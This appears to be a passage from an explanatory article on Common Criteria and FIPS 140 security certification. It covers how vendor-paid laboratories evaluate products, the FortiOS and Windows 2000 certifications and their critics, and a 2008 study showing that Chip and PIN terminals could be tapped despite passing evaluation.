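# Common Criteria and FIPS 140: security certification by laboratories the vendor pays

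## How a product is certified, and who pays whom

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two main government-backed schemes for certifying the security of information technology. Common Criteria, also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, covers almost any product with security functions, including operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. FIPS 140 is a United States government standard that covers only the component of a product that performs cryptography. The United States and Canada run its certification programme together.

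Under both schemes, the vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, usually a commercial firm, to test its product. The laboratory sends its findings to a certifier, usually a government body, which reviews them and issues the certificate. Certification is meant to spare buyers an examination they could not carry out themselves. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey by a former evaluator at an American laboratory of how evaluations go wrong, gives the example of a government agency that buys a firewall and has no practical way to audit its internals. Certification also gives vendors access to markets. For example, American agencies that buy for national security systems need products certified against requirements from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American certifier for Common Criteria.

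### From government evaluators to paid laboratories

Formal security evaluation goes back to a 1970 report by a US Department of Defense task force, led by Willis Ware, on computers that held classified information and were used by many people at once. The report recommended that "expert technical personnel acting for the Responsible Authority" inspect and test each system (quoted in Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, *How Certification Systems Fail*, 2012). The Responsible Authority was the head of the department or agency that ran the computer, so the testers worked for the organization whose secrets were at risk. That official also decided how long and how thorough the tests would be.

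The Ware Report formed the basis for the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book, which graded systems from C1 up to A1 by how carefully their makers had engineered the protection of classified information. National Security Agency (NSA) engineers did the evaluations themselves. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to have a system evaluated, and the evaluation then often took two to three years. Certified products lagged well behind what was on sale elsewhere.

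European governments responded with their own criteria, ITSEC, and divided the work differently. Government laboratories kept the highest levels of evaluation, while commercial laboratories did the rest under state regulation, for a fee from the vendor. After the Cold War this model prevailed in the form of Common Criteria. Common Criteria also had a wider scope than the Orange Book, which dealt only with keeping classified information secret. It let a group of buyers or vendors write down the threats that mattered for their kind of product.

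According to Anderson and Fuloria, the officials behind the change wanted to extend evaluation from defence computing to a much greater range of uses, have more products evaluated and bring down costs. Commercial laboratories could serve these aims because they can hire when demand rises, a vendor can go to another if the first is busy, and the vendor's fee pays for work that public engineers would otherwise do. European governments also had a trade argument. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 7 April 1995* (1995) treated common criteria as the basis for countries to recognise each other's certificates and as a requirement for a single market in secure products. Murdoch and his co-authors, who criticise the result, accept that there were good economic reasons for the move. The case of the card payment terminals covers their main complaint, that a vendor will tend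 to pick a lenient laboratory.

### A firewall under Common Criteria

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between two networks. FortiGate is a family of firewalls from the Californian company Fortinet, and FortiOS is the software that runs on them. FortiOS 7.2.8 is a useful example because Fortinet took it through Common Criteria in two countries, by different routes. NIAP's *FortiGate/FortiOS 7.2 Validation Report* (2025) records the American result of October 2025, and Brown's *Certification Report FortiOS® 7.2, version 7.2.8* (2026) records the Dutch result of February 2026.

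The vendor starts by writing a document called the security target. It identifies the part of the product to be evaluated, known as the target of evaluation, and its exact version, and lists the security properties the vendor claims for that part and the assumptions behind those claims. The Dutch security target for FortiOS runs to 60 pages in the copy at sec-certs (2026), an open-source project that analyses certification documents. The evaluators examine only what is in the security target, so the vendor's choice of what to include matters a good deal. Fortinet's, for instance, describes a local console inside a secure area and leaves it to the customer to provide one. Patel gives a more serious example: if a security target leaves password checking to a company's central directory, authentication becomes an assumption and nobody tests it.

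The claims within the evaluation's scope are written as functional requirements. For example, FortiOS must block a user after a set number of failed logins and encrypt remote administrators' sessions. Assurance requirements cover the evidence for these claims. They specify which design documents the vendor provides, how it tracks versions, how much testing it does and how hard the evaluators look for weaknesses.

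A vendor can take both kinds of requirement from a protection profile, a published set of requirements for a class of products. Fortinet did so on the American route, combining a base profile for network devices with a module for firewalls, another for gateways to virtual private networks, and a package for the remote-login protocol SSH. NIAP requires exact conformance, so the security target must include every requirement in the profile and no others. The tests are also public, and ND-iTC, the committee that maintains the network-device profiles, issued a new edition of the tests in March 2026, *Evaluation Activities for Stateful Traffic Filter Firewalls PP-Module* (2026).

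Fortinet claimed an evaluation assurance level (EAL) on the Dutch route. The seven EALs are the older way of setting how deep an evaluation goes, which NIAP has since dropped.

| Level | Name | Language of the design documents |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Ordinary prose |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Ordinary prose |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Ordinary prose |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Ordinary prose |
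| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Partly in a fixed notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mostly in a fixed notation |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Largely mathematical |

The names and gradation of the design documents come from Young's lecture in *Common Criteria Evaluations*. Each level is a set of assurance requirements, and a vendor may add individual requirements to it. FortiOS holds EAL4 with one addition, a systematic procedure for handling reported flaws. Certifiers write this combination as EAL4+. A higher number means the laboratory verified the claims more extensively. India's certifier warns on its site, Common Criteria India, that a higher number does not by itself mean better security, because a vendor can have a very modest claim examined in great depth.

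Once the security target is drafted, the vendor signs a contract with a laboratory. Fortinet hired Lightship Security in Baltimore for the American evaluation and SGS Brightsight in Delft for the Dutch one. Evaluators everywhere follow the Common Evaluation Methodology, a companion standard that divides each assurance requirement into small checks called work units. They record a written verdict for each work unit. They check the security target for consistency and then read the design documents, the user guidance and the records of how the vendor develops and delivers the product. The Dutch evaluation file also includes an audit of Fortinet's site in Burnaby.

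The evaluators then set up the product for testing by following the vendor's instructions, because the certificate will apply only to the resulting setup, called the evaluated configuration. Patel describes an evaluator testing a device whose security target lists twelve cipher suites, the combinations of algorithms it may use to protect a connection. The evaluator offers them one at a time and finds that the device accepts nine. The evaluator also presents the device with deliberately broken digital certificates and reads the captured network traffic to see whether it rejects them. Some results are hard to prove. When a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted channel, the capture shows only a closed connection, so the evidence that it refused for the right reason rests partly on the evaluator's notes.

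Evaluators have more discretion when they search for vulnerabilities. Brightsight's evaluators studied how FortiOS implements each security function, scanned it with Nmap and Nessus, and searched public records for known weaknesses in the product and its third-party code. They set aside potential vulnerabilities that they judged unexploitable or that the guidance already addressed, and devised penetration tests for the rest. None of these tests found an exploitable vulnerability.

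The laboratory records all verdicts and their evidence in an Evaluation Technical Report, which it sends to the certifier. The report is not public because, as Brown notes in a footnote, it contains information proprietary to the developer, the evaluator or both. In the United States, NIAP assigned validators from the MITRE Corporation, who monitored the laboratory during the evaluation, advised it on technical questions, and reviewed the individual work units and successive versions of the report. They concluded that the report's findings were accurate and its conclusions justified. The certifier then publishes a shorter certification report, which NIAP calls a validation report. Under the rules, a certificate must always come with this shorter report and the security target, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* explains to buyers.

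The two FortiOS reports cover different things. The Dutch evaluation included virus detection, web filtering and intrusion prevention, and it applies to FortiOS on a FortiGate appliance or as a virtual machine. NIAP's overview of the evaluated functions has no heading for virus detection or intrusion prevention. The American certificate applies only to physical appliances, of which it lists dozens of models, so it does not cover a customer who runs version 7.2.8 as a virtual machine. The software also differs slightly, since the two laboratories had builds with different tags.

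### An encryption library under FIPS 140

Much of a firewall's security depends on its cryptography, which vendors usually get from a library of routines for encryption, signatures and random numbers that other software calls. Suppose a vendor wants to sell such a library to the American government. FIPS 140 certification covers a cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary. The vendor has to decide which files belong to the module, and the application that calls the library stays outside it.

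The vendor also picks one of four security levels. Level 1 requires correctly implemented approved algorithms and little physical protection. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals, and level 3 adds defences that resist it. Anderson and Fuloria describe level 4 as a claim that there is no known way to extract the keys from the equipment, whether by drilling or by measuring its power consumption. Vendors generally have pure software libraries certified at level 1, since these have no casing to protect.

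The algorithms need their own certificates. In the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, the library computes answers to test inputs, and the programme compares them with the correct ones. NIAP requires the same certificates in Common Criteria evaluations, so the FortiGate report lists their numbers for each hardware model. Each certificate must match the product exactly. Patel says the usual failures are that the certificate covers the library but not the key size the vendor claims, that the vendor earned it on a different processor, or that it predates a patch in the shipping version. A laboratory cannot resolve any of these until the vendor gets a new certificate.

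An accredited laboratory begins testing the module as a whole once it has a contract with the vendor and has received the module and its documents. It works through the Derived Test Requirements, which translate the standard into specific checks. The *Modules In Process List*, a page that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last updated in April 2026, describes the next steps. The laboratory submits its full documentation with a signed letter recommending validation, the FIPS 140 term for certification. For some types of submission, NIST charges a fee to recover its costs and does not process the file until it receives payment. Staff of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the joint American and Canadian certifier, do a quick first check and may send comments back to the laboratory. The file then waits until reviewers are free.

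The reviewers read the documents and return a consolidated set of comments. The laboratory responds, running further tests if necessary, and the exchange continues until every comment is resolved. After a final joint check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list. Buyers also get the module's security policy, a public document that serves much the same purpose as a security target. It describes the module's boundary, its security level and how to operate it in its approved mode.

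### Money and authority

In every variant of the procedure, the vendor pays the laboratory, and a public body or its delegate decides whether the laboratory may test.

| | Common Criteria, United States | Common Criteria, Netherlands | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and pays the laboratory | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Accredits or licenses it | NIST's accreditation programme (NVLAP), with approval by NIAP | TrustCB, which requires accreditation to the laboratory standard ISO 17025 | NIST's accreditation programme (NVLAP) |
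| Reviews its report and issues the certificate | NIAP | TrustCB | CMVP |
| Can end its right to test | NVLAP and NIAP | TrustCB | NVLAP |

In the Netherlands, a private company, TrustCB, fills the role that an agency has in most countries. It issues certificates and licenses laboratories in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior. In the United States, NIAP is a joint effort of the NSA and NIST. The NSA once did the evaluations itself and now helps supervise the firms that do them.

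A careless laboratory can lose its licence, and with it all its evaluation business. This threat is supposed to keep standards up even though the laboratory's customers have no interest in strict evaluation. It is doubtful how well the threat works, since Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no licence that any government had revoked by 2012. A milder and much more common measure is for the certifier to send the report on an individual product back with comments until it is satisfied, which delays the vendor.

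### Cost and duration

Patel wrote in 2026 that Common Criteria evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More detailed figures are old. Young's undated lecture gives $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. Its prices are probably more than a decade out of date, because it describes a rule on recognition between countries that lapsed in 2014. If its timings were accurate then, the commercial laboratories were faster than Orange Book evaluations, which took two to three years, though not by much at EAL4.

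Brightsight's evaluators spent 4.5 weeks testing FortiOS, but the software was about a year and a half old when its first certificate appeared in October 2025. The reference numbers of its manuals and release notes point to the spring of 2024. A second certificate followed in February 2026. Some of the gap may be time before the contracts, or time spent on paperwork and corrections, but the reports do not break it down.

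### Recognition between countries

Repeating this process in every country would be too expensive for a vendor. The governments that use Common Criteria therefore recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The signatories to the Common Criteria Portal's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) come from Australia, Canada, France and Germany, among others. By May 2026, 18 member countries issued certificates and another 18 only accepted them, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). For example, the list of certified firewalls that Japan's information-technology agency published in August 2026 includes the FortiGate, with the United States as the country of certification and a link to the American report (IPA, 2026).

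Countries can start or stop issuing certificates. Britain stopped in 2019, and the notice in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* cites limited demand and a view that running a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of the British agency's resources. The arrangement therefore did not relieve the state of all cost, because somebody still has to employ the certifiers.

Since September 2014, members have had to recognize a certificate in full only if it is based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international committee writes and the members endorse, or if it goes no higher than EAL2, with or without a component for handling flaws. Before that, the limit was EAL4. A certificate at EAL3 or above without such a profile counts abroad as EAL2, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*. Members outside Europe therefore only have to recognize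 the Dutch EAL4 certificate for FortiOS as EAL2. Within Europe, an older agreement among a smaller group of countries covers certificates up to EAL4 for all products, and higher levels in certain technical fields.

Recognition also expires. Since June 2019, the international portal has archived certificates five years after they were issued, unless the certifier extends them.

### What a certificate claims

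A Common Criteria certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target and by the prescribed method, and that the certifier reviewed that work. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, says that a certified product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope the security target defined. A FIPS 140 certificate is even narrower, covering only the module within its boundary and not the application around it.

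The certifier does not claim that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and it does not recommend the product. It makes no statement about other settings, the next version of the software, or functions outside the target of evaluation, even those customers use most. NIAP disclaims any warranty and any endorsement by a US government agency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* does the same, though the same page advises readers to buy certified products because they reduce the risk of compromise. Brown adds that the FortiOS evaluation did not rate the strength of the product's cryptographic algorithms, and that customers should decide for themselves how long they are willing to go without a new assessment, because methods of attack evolve.

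Ware's task force had foreseen part of this and asked for three kinds of certification: one for the design of a system, one for each installation, including the people and procedures around the machine, and one repeated from time to time as circumstances changed. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 both certify the design, as Murdoch and his co-authors point out. The customer has to find out whether a particular FortiGate is set up the way the laboratory had it, and whether it still runs the version the laboratory tested.

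## Windows 2000 at EAL4, and the American switch to fixed test lists

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000, its operating system for office computers and servers, had earned a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Microsoft (2002) described a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment" and quoted Richard Clarke, chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, who called the certification "a great step forward". Within days Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a mailing-list thread, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), that EAL4 could fairly be described as "nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use today". The disagreement was mostly about the requirements behind the certificate, which few buyers had read.

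### What Microsoft had evaluated

Microsoft hired the laboratory of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a government contractor, and NIAP assigned validators from the Aerospace Corporation to oversee it. SAIC also prepared the *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) for Microsoft, according to its title page, so the same company drafted the claims and then judged whether the product met them.

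The target of evaluation was three editions of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. It included the basic security functions of an operating system, such as logging in, controlling who may open which file, keeping an audit log and encrypting files on disk. It excluded e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates.

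The requirements came, with some additions, from the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which adapted the Orange Book's C2 class, written in 1985, to Common Criteria. The NSA intended the profile for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual breaches. The profile did not cover determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents, and it only partly covered malicious developers and administrators.

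The profile is also based on the assumptions that the computers are in rooms with controlled access, the administrators are competent and honest, and the users cooperate. Another assumption is that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy. Taken literally, this assumption rules out an ordinary internet connection.

The NSA listed no threats in the profile because it had derived the requirements from Defense Department policy. SAIC added nine for Windows, including a fake login screen that collects passwords, tampering with the audit log, and data left in memory for the next user to find. None of the nine describes malicious code that arrives by e-mail or from a website. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the intended setting as "a relatively benign environment", though one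 where some users could be expected to try to get round the controls.

The profile required only EAL3. Microsoft chose EAL4 and added a systematic procedure for handling reported flaws. At the higher level, SAIC examined the claims more closely, but the evaluation did not assume a stronger attacker.

Windows also failed to meet two of the profile's requirements as written. The profile required both a filter for choosing in advance which events the system records and a way to search the records afterwards. Windows offered only the search, but NIAP ruled that either method was meant to suffice. The profile also required a check that the underlying hardware behaves as the software assumes. Microsoft and SAIC argued that the hardware was part of the target of evaluation, so there was nothing underneath to check, and NIAP eventually agreed. Both rulings are reasonable, and NIAP made them public,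 but in each case the laboratory raised the matter together with the customer whose product it was evaluating.

Microsoft kept issuing security patches after Windows 2000 was certified. A reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN counted two "critical" Microsoft bulletins and one "important" one in the first twelve days of December (construx, 2002, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*). The comment does not name the affected products, so it is weak evidence about Windows 2000. The patches did not breach the certificate, which covered Microsoft's procedure for repairing flaws and did not guarantee that there were none. But a customer who installed a patch was no longer running the certified version. That version's certificate remained valid until September 2012, according to sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*.

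### Shapiro's critique and the defence

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro argued that a buyer learns nothing useful from an EAL alone. He imagined a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A vendor could write a program that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4, but the customer would be no better off.

Shapiro thought the requirements for Windows were far too weak. He translated the profile's exclusions as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and added that customers should not install software unless they trusted its developer completely. He accepted that this was the most complete profile for operating systems at the time. He also accepted that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux did no better, although he considered them harder to penetrate. On the mailing list, he objected to the NSA's statement that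 the profile suited a "moderate" level of risk. He attributed such wording to "grade inflation" by people who feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

Shapiro also thought little of EAL4, which he said meant that evaluators had reviewed the design documents by undemanding criteria, while "essentially none of the code is inspected". He compared it to a financial audit in which the auditor checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. Microsoft had thus spent millions of dollars to show, with fairly strong confidence, that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. Shapiro was not a neutral observer, since he was working on a research operating system, EROS, that he expected to reach EAL7 one day, but anyone could check his reading of the profile.

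The fullest reply came two years later in a blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004). Jarvis agreed that the profile was not enough to protect a computer connected to the internet, and asked who had ever claimed that it was. Jarvis argued that customers should read the security target and compare it with their own list of needs, and did not think the framework was to blame if they compared products by EAL alone.

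Jarvis also corrected Shapiro, pointing out that the evaluation methodology requires evaluators at EAL4 to examine a subset of the source code as well as the design. The evaluator decides how large the subset is, and is supposed to keep sampling if the first batch raises concerns. NIAP gives no figure for how much of the Windows code SAIC read, and the detailed part of the laboratory's report is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sample was large enough to matter.

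The official documents support Jarvis on whether anyone had claimed too much, since they state plainly that the evaluation assumed a benign environment and excluded some services. Microsoft's publicity was less careful. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) noted that the company had "heavily touted" the certificate. In *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, a page for customers, Microsoft called the requirements stringent and promised guidance on running Windows "in a secure network environment". Readers had to consult the security target to learn what kind of environment the evaluation had assumed. The defence works for a buyer with the time and training to read that document, but certification was supposed to help buyers who lack both.

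### The complaint about paperwork

Shapiro's comparison with an audit that never checks the numbers applied to the whole scheme, and others made similar complaints. In March 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on NIAP. The subtitle of GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) cited both benefits and "considerable challenges". According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), the auditors found that evaluations took too long and that NIAP had done too little to educate agencies and vendors. They also criticised NIAP, by then nine years old, for having no metrics or other evidence that Common Criteria made products more secure, though they did not find that evaluation failed to work.

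The following year, Route Fifty's *Under attack* collected the views of vendors and critics. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at the security company Symantec, said of its evaluations, "We're just going through the motions." He added that nothing in a protection profile could assure customers that the company had done a good job of avoiding vulnerabilities. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said, "You are not testing the product at all. You are testing the paperwork." He would have accepted the process if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but at millions of dollars he wanted vendors to spend the money on the product instead.

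Paller's complaint is too strong as a description of the rules. For Windows 2000, SAIC installed five configurations and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each. It repeated Microsoft's manual tests on some of the configurations and wrote more tests for areas it thought Microsoft had covered poorly. However, Microsoft had written most of the tests. They checked whether security functions behaved as described, and a program can pass every such test and still contain a bug that lets an attacker in.

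The complaint is stronger at the lower levels. The profile behind the Windows certificate sets its assurance requirements at EAL3, and they do not include examining source code. Route Fifty counted 186 products validated in the United States, with 5 at EAL1, 90 at EAL2 and 33 at EAL3. More than two thirds therefore held a rating that did not require anyone outside the vendor to look at the code. Shapiro told Route Fifty that even the highest levels only required the code to match its specification, without a review for bugs.

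Shapiro's criticism had by then softened a little. He considered evaluation no worse than other inspection processes, but not worth its cost. He mainly proposed publishing the whole trail of evidence, including source code, so that customers could repeat an evaluation and confirm its result. He acknowledged that vendors of proprietary software were unlikely to agree.

Richard Smith, a computer scientist at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota who had worked on evaluations for a vendor, gave a more favourable assessment. Jackson, in *The Common Criteria*, reports Smith's study of 860 product evaluations between 1984 and 2005. Smith thought that evaluation did make products more secure, and that the system was better than nothing. Many vendors seem to have been less convinced. Only 30 percent of those that had ever taken part had put more than one product through evaluation. Of the vendors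 taking part since 2002, 49 percent appeared to have dropped out, even after Smith allowed for mergers and bankruptcies. He cited a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000, and said that aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could double a product's development time. These figures relate to the commercial return on a certificate and don't show whether the products became any safer, which was the question the GAO had asked.

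### From graded levels to fixed tests

NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, told Route Fifty that defending the programme was "a full-time effort" and that her agency was exploring "all kinds of alternatives". NIAP eventually dropped the EALs and required products to conform exactly to a protection profile, with a prescribed test for each requirement.

The change took several years. NIAP was still certifying by EAL in September 2009, when Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 received EAL4+ certificates after another SAIC evaluation, as Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* records. The profile Shapiro had criticized expired that December, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*. The international limits on recognition described earlier took effect in September 2014. By 2015 NIAP was issuing numbered rulings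 on the wording of its new profiles, including one on conflicting lists of cipher suites for wireless equipment. The 2022 revision of Common Criteria added exact conformance to the standard, along with a new part on how to write prescribed tests.

The reform addresses much of Shapiro's complaint about requirements. A vendor can no longer combine a high level with a modest list of claims, because the profile sets both. Buyers can also compare products more easily, since two firewalls certified against the same profile have undergone the same tests, whereas the vendors of two firewalls at EAL4 may have made quite different claims. In evaluations by EAL, as Patel notes, the vendor writes the test plan, and the laboratory measures the plan's coverage against the vendor's own description of the product.

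Fixed tests should also save time, because the vendor can read them in advance and the laboratory does not have to design new tests for each product. It is unclear whether they have saved time, and Patel gives no figures from before and after the switch.

The reform removed the grades that showed how deeply a product had been examined. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* sets Windows 2000 beside a Ciena network device that NIAP certified in January 2016. For Windows, the software extracted 19 assurance requirements, including an examination of source code, a detailed design and an analysis of how deeply the developer had tested. For the Ciena device it found seven, all at the lowest grade. The count exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the detailed tests that a profile prescribes. But a vendor whose product would pass a closer examination can no longer show this on an American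 certificate. Fortinet, for example, had to go to the Netherlands for its EAL4.

Exact conformance did not end the kind of negotiation that helped Windows 2000 get certified. Patel cites a 2021 NIAP ruling on a profile that required devices to store audit records locally. The ruling came after a product on the market turned out to have no local audit storage. A profile applies to a whole category of products, so someone still has to decide what happens when one of them does not fit.

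### Twelve cipher suites, one at a time

The test of twelve cipher suites mentioned earlier shows how a prescribed test works. The device is a server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections, and its security target lists twelve suites. When a client connects, it sends a list of the suites it can use, and the server picks one. A connection offering all twelve would therefore show only which one the server prefers.

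To get round this, the evaluator sets up a test client that offers a single suite, connects to the device and records the network traffic. If the device supports that suite, its reply names the suite and the two sides complete the connection. Otherwise the device rejects the connection. The evaluator repeats this for each suite on the list. Nine of the twelve connections succeed and three fail, so the claim in the security target is false.

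The device may still be secure, since nobody can attack it through a suite it does not support. Patel argues more generally that an evaluation checks whether a set of documents matches a device. Evaluators now test the real product by a fixed procedure, but the old complaint about paperwork still applies in this sense, because the result can be a correction to a document.

Similar tests also catch mismatches that an attacker could exploit. A device may accept an outdated protocol version that the vendor says it rejects, or trust a chain of digital certificates after the evaluator has deliberately invalidated one of them.

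Patel rarely suspects deceit behind such mismatches. Vendors copy a security target from an earlier product, or write it from a specification sheet instead of the software they ship. Sometimes following the vendor's own instructions for reaching the certified settings switches off a feature that the security target lists. Whatever the cause, the laboratory stops testing the affected requirements. The vendor must either change the product or amend the security target within the choices the profile allows. An amended security target goes back for review. Vendors could avoid most of this by running the published tests themselves before they send in the product.

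### What still goes wrong

Patel's wider list of failures draws on one evaluator's experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, supplemented by public documents and earlier research. Because of client confidentiality, it omits the laboratory's own cases, and its firsthand examples are generalised and name no vendor. The list helps explain how an evaluation can go wrong, but Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs, so it can't be used to estimate how many evaluations do.

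Some evaluations go wrong before testing starts, when the vendor decides which parts of the product to include. Including a third-party component may leave the laboratory waiting for design documents that nobody can supply, while too narrow a scope leaves out functions that customers rely on. Patel blames marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible, and consultants who look for the smallest claim that will pass. During a single evaluation of its JBoss server software, Red Hat removed requirements in one version of the security target and added components in a later one, according to the document's revision history.

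Much of the testing consists of making a device refuse something. It has to refuse for the right reason, so a device that rejects a broken certificate chain with an unrelated error has not passed. If the connection is encrypted, the recorded traffic does not show the reason, as with the rejected password described earlier. Other failures cannot be triggered from outside. For instance, a device may have to shut down if its self-test fails, but a healthy device passes its self-test. The vendor then supplies a modified build, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers buy. Patel proposes that vendors build in a supported way to trigger such failures and have the device log why it refused.

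Testing is also less thorough when the device acts as a client. In the cipher-suite test the device was the server, and the evaluator controlled the client, which had all the necessary tools. When a firewall connects outwards, to a logging server for example, it has to start the connection itself with settings the evaluator chooses, and many products offer no convenient way to do this. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device and run them there. A buyer cannot tell from the certificate which requirements were easy to test thoroughly and which needed improvised tests. The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact.

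Evaluators who follow the vendor's setup guide sometimes cannot reach the evaluated configuration. Steps are missing or in the wrong order, or the guide refers to a menu that the vendor renamed in an earlier version, and the evaluator has to reset the device and start again. In other cases the guide works until the device restarts and loses a setting. An ordinary administrator who later follows the guide, without the test plan or the evaluator's experience, is likely to have more trouble.

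Many administrators never try to put a certified product into its evaluated configuration. Vendors usually put the certified settings in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and Patel thinks customers can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Microsoft had similarly put the settings for Windows 2000 in three special guides and a set of configuration templates. It advised customers to test the settings thoroughly before applying them, because it had chosen them to meet the certification requirements. Patel proposes a command that shows an administrator whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Some vendors already supply such tools.

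Buyers are more likely to overestimate the search for vulnerabilities than any other part of an evaluation. Under American profiles, evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then test the product for the ones they find. They assume an attacker of basic attack potential, meaning someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The reform has therefore done little to answer Shapiro's objection that the people who attack certified systems are more capable than the evaluation assumes.

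Evaluators can miss even known flaws because they search by name. If a vendor has not disclosed that its product contains an old encryption library, they have no reason to look up that library's vulnerabilities. A complete list of components would fix this at little cost. Unknown flaws are harder to find because the methodology cannot prescribe how, and the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel advises vendors that expect stronger attackers to pay for deeper testing separately, though under exact conformance the certificate cannot include the result.

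## Card payment terminals: what happens when the vendor chooses the laboratory

It matters that the vendor picks the laboratory, because the search for vulnerabilities depends heavily on the individual evaluator. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied card payment terminals in British shops and argued, in *Thinking inside the box*, that a vendor will naturally pick the laboratory that offers the least demanding evaluation and charges the least.

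### The terminals and the tap

A PIN entry device is the keypad and card reader on which a customer pays in a shop. Under the British system, Chip and PIN, the customer types a PIN, the device sends it to the card, and the card's chip checks it. British banks had chosen cheap cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, so the device sent the PIN unencrypted. The card also sent the device a copy of the data on its magnetic strip, for compatibility with older equipment. Anyone who intercepted this data and the PIN could make a working magnetic-strip card and withdraw cash in a country that had not yet adopted chips.

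The researchers studied two of the most widely used devices in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, by then owned by the terminal maker Verifone. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece. Both models had passed an evaluation for the card company Visa, which accepted a device if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device, or if planting a bug that stole PINs would trigger detection, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. Any one of these four conditions was enough.

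The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. The profile required the device to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping equipment, either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically in a way that preserved the security policy.

The designers of both terminals had worked hard on tamper protection. Opening the Ingenico's case released a switch, one layer of its circuit board was a sensor mesh to detect drilling, and resin encased its processor. In the Dione, resin held the keypad and processor together, which made keystrokes difficult to intercept. These measures protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but an attacker could still reach the line between the card and the processor in both devices.

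The Ingenico has a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, which users can open without setting off an alarm. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's plastic wall until it touched a 1 mm hole in the circuit board that carried the card's data. The tap left no mark on the outside, and a small recorder would fit in the same compartment. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed a 4 cm needle into a cable connector. With some practice, either tap took minutes to attach. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, they tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

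Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson say in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a question-and-answer page about the study, that the equipment for recording and analysing transactions cost a couple of hundred pounds. An earlier survey of such weaknesses, apparently done mostly in 2005 and with help from Ingenico's own engineers, had already described the same classes of attack.

The paper does not put all the blame on the evaluators. It also describes an attack that the researchers had not yet built, in which a criminal slides a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot to read the data passing between the card and the reader. The researchers doubted that any cheap, compact device could resist this, so the laboratories may have been testing against an impossible requirement. That is a reasonable excuse for missing the hidden circuit, but it does little to excuse missing a paperclip in an unprotected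 compartment. A laboratory that thought the requirement impossible could also have said so and failed the product.

### The answers, and the missing certifier

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to Ingenico, Verifone, Visa, APACS and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that then ran the British certification scheme. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the devices would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. Ingenico did not answer the questions. Visa downloaded the draft but never acknowledged it. Verifone passed responsibility to Visa, APACS and GCHQ.

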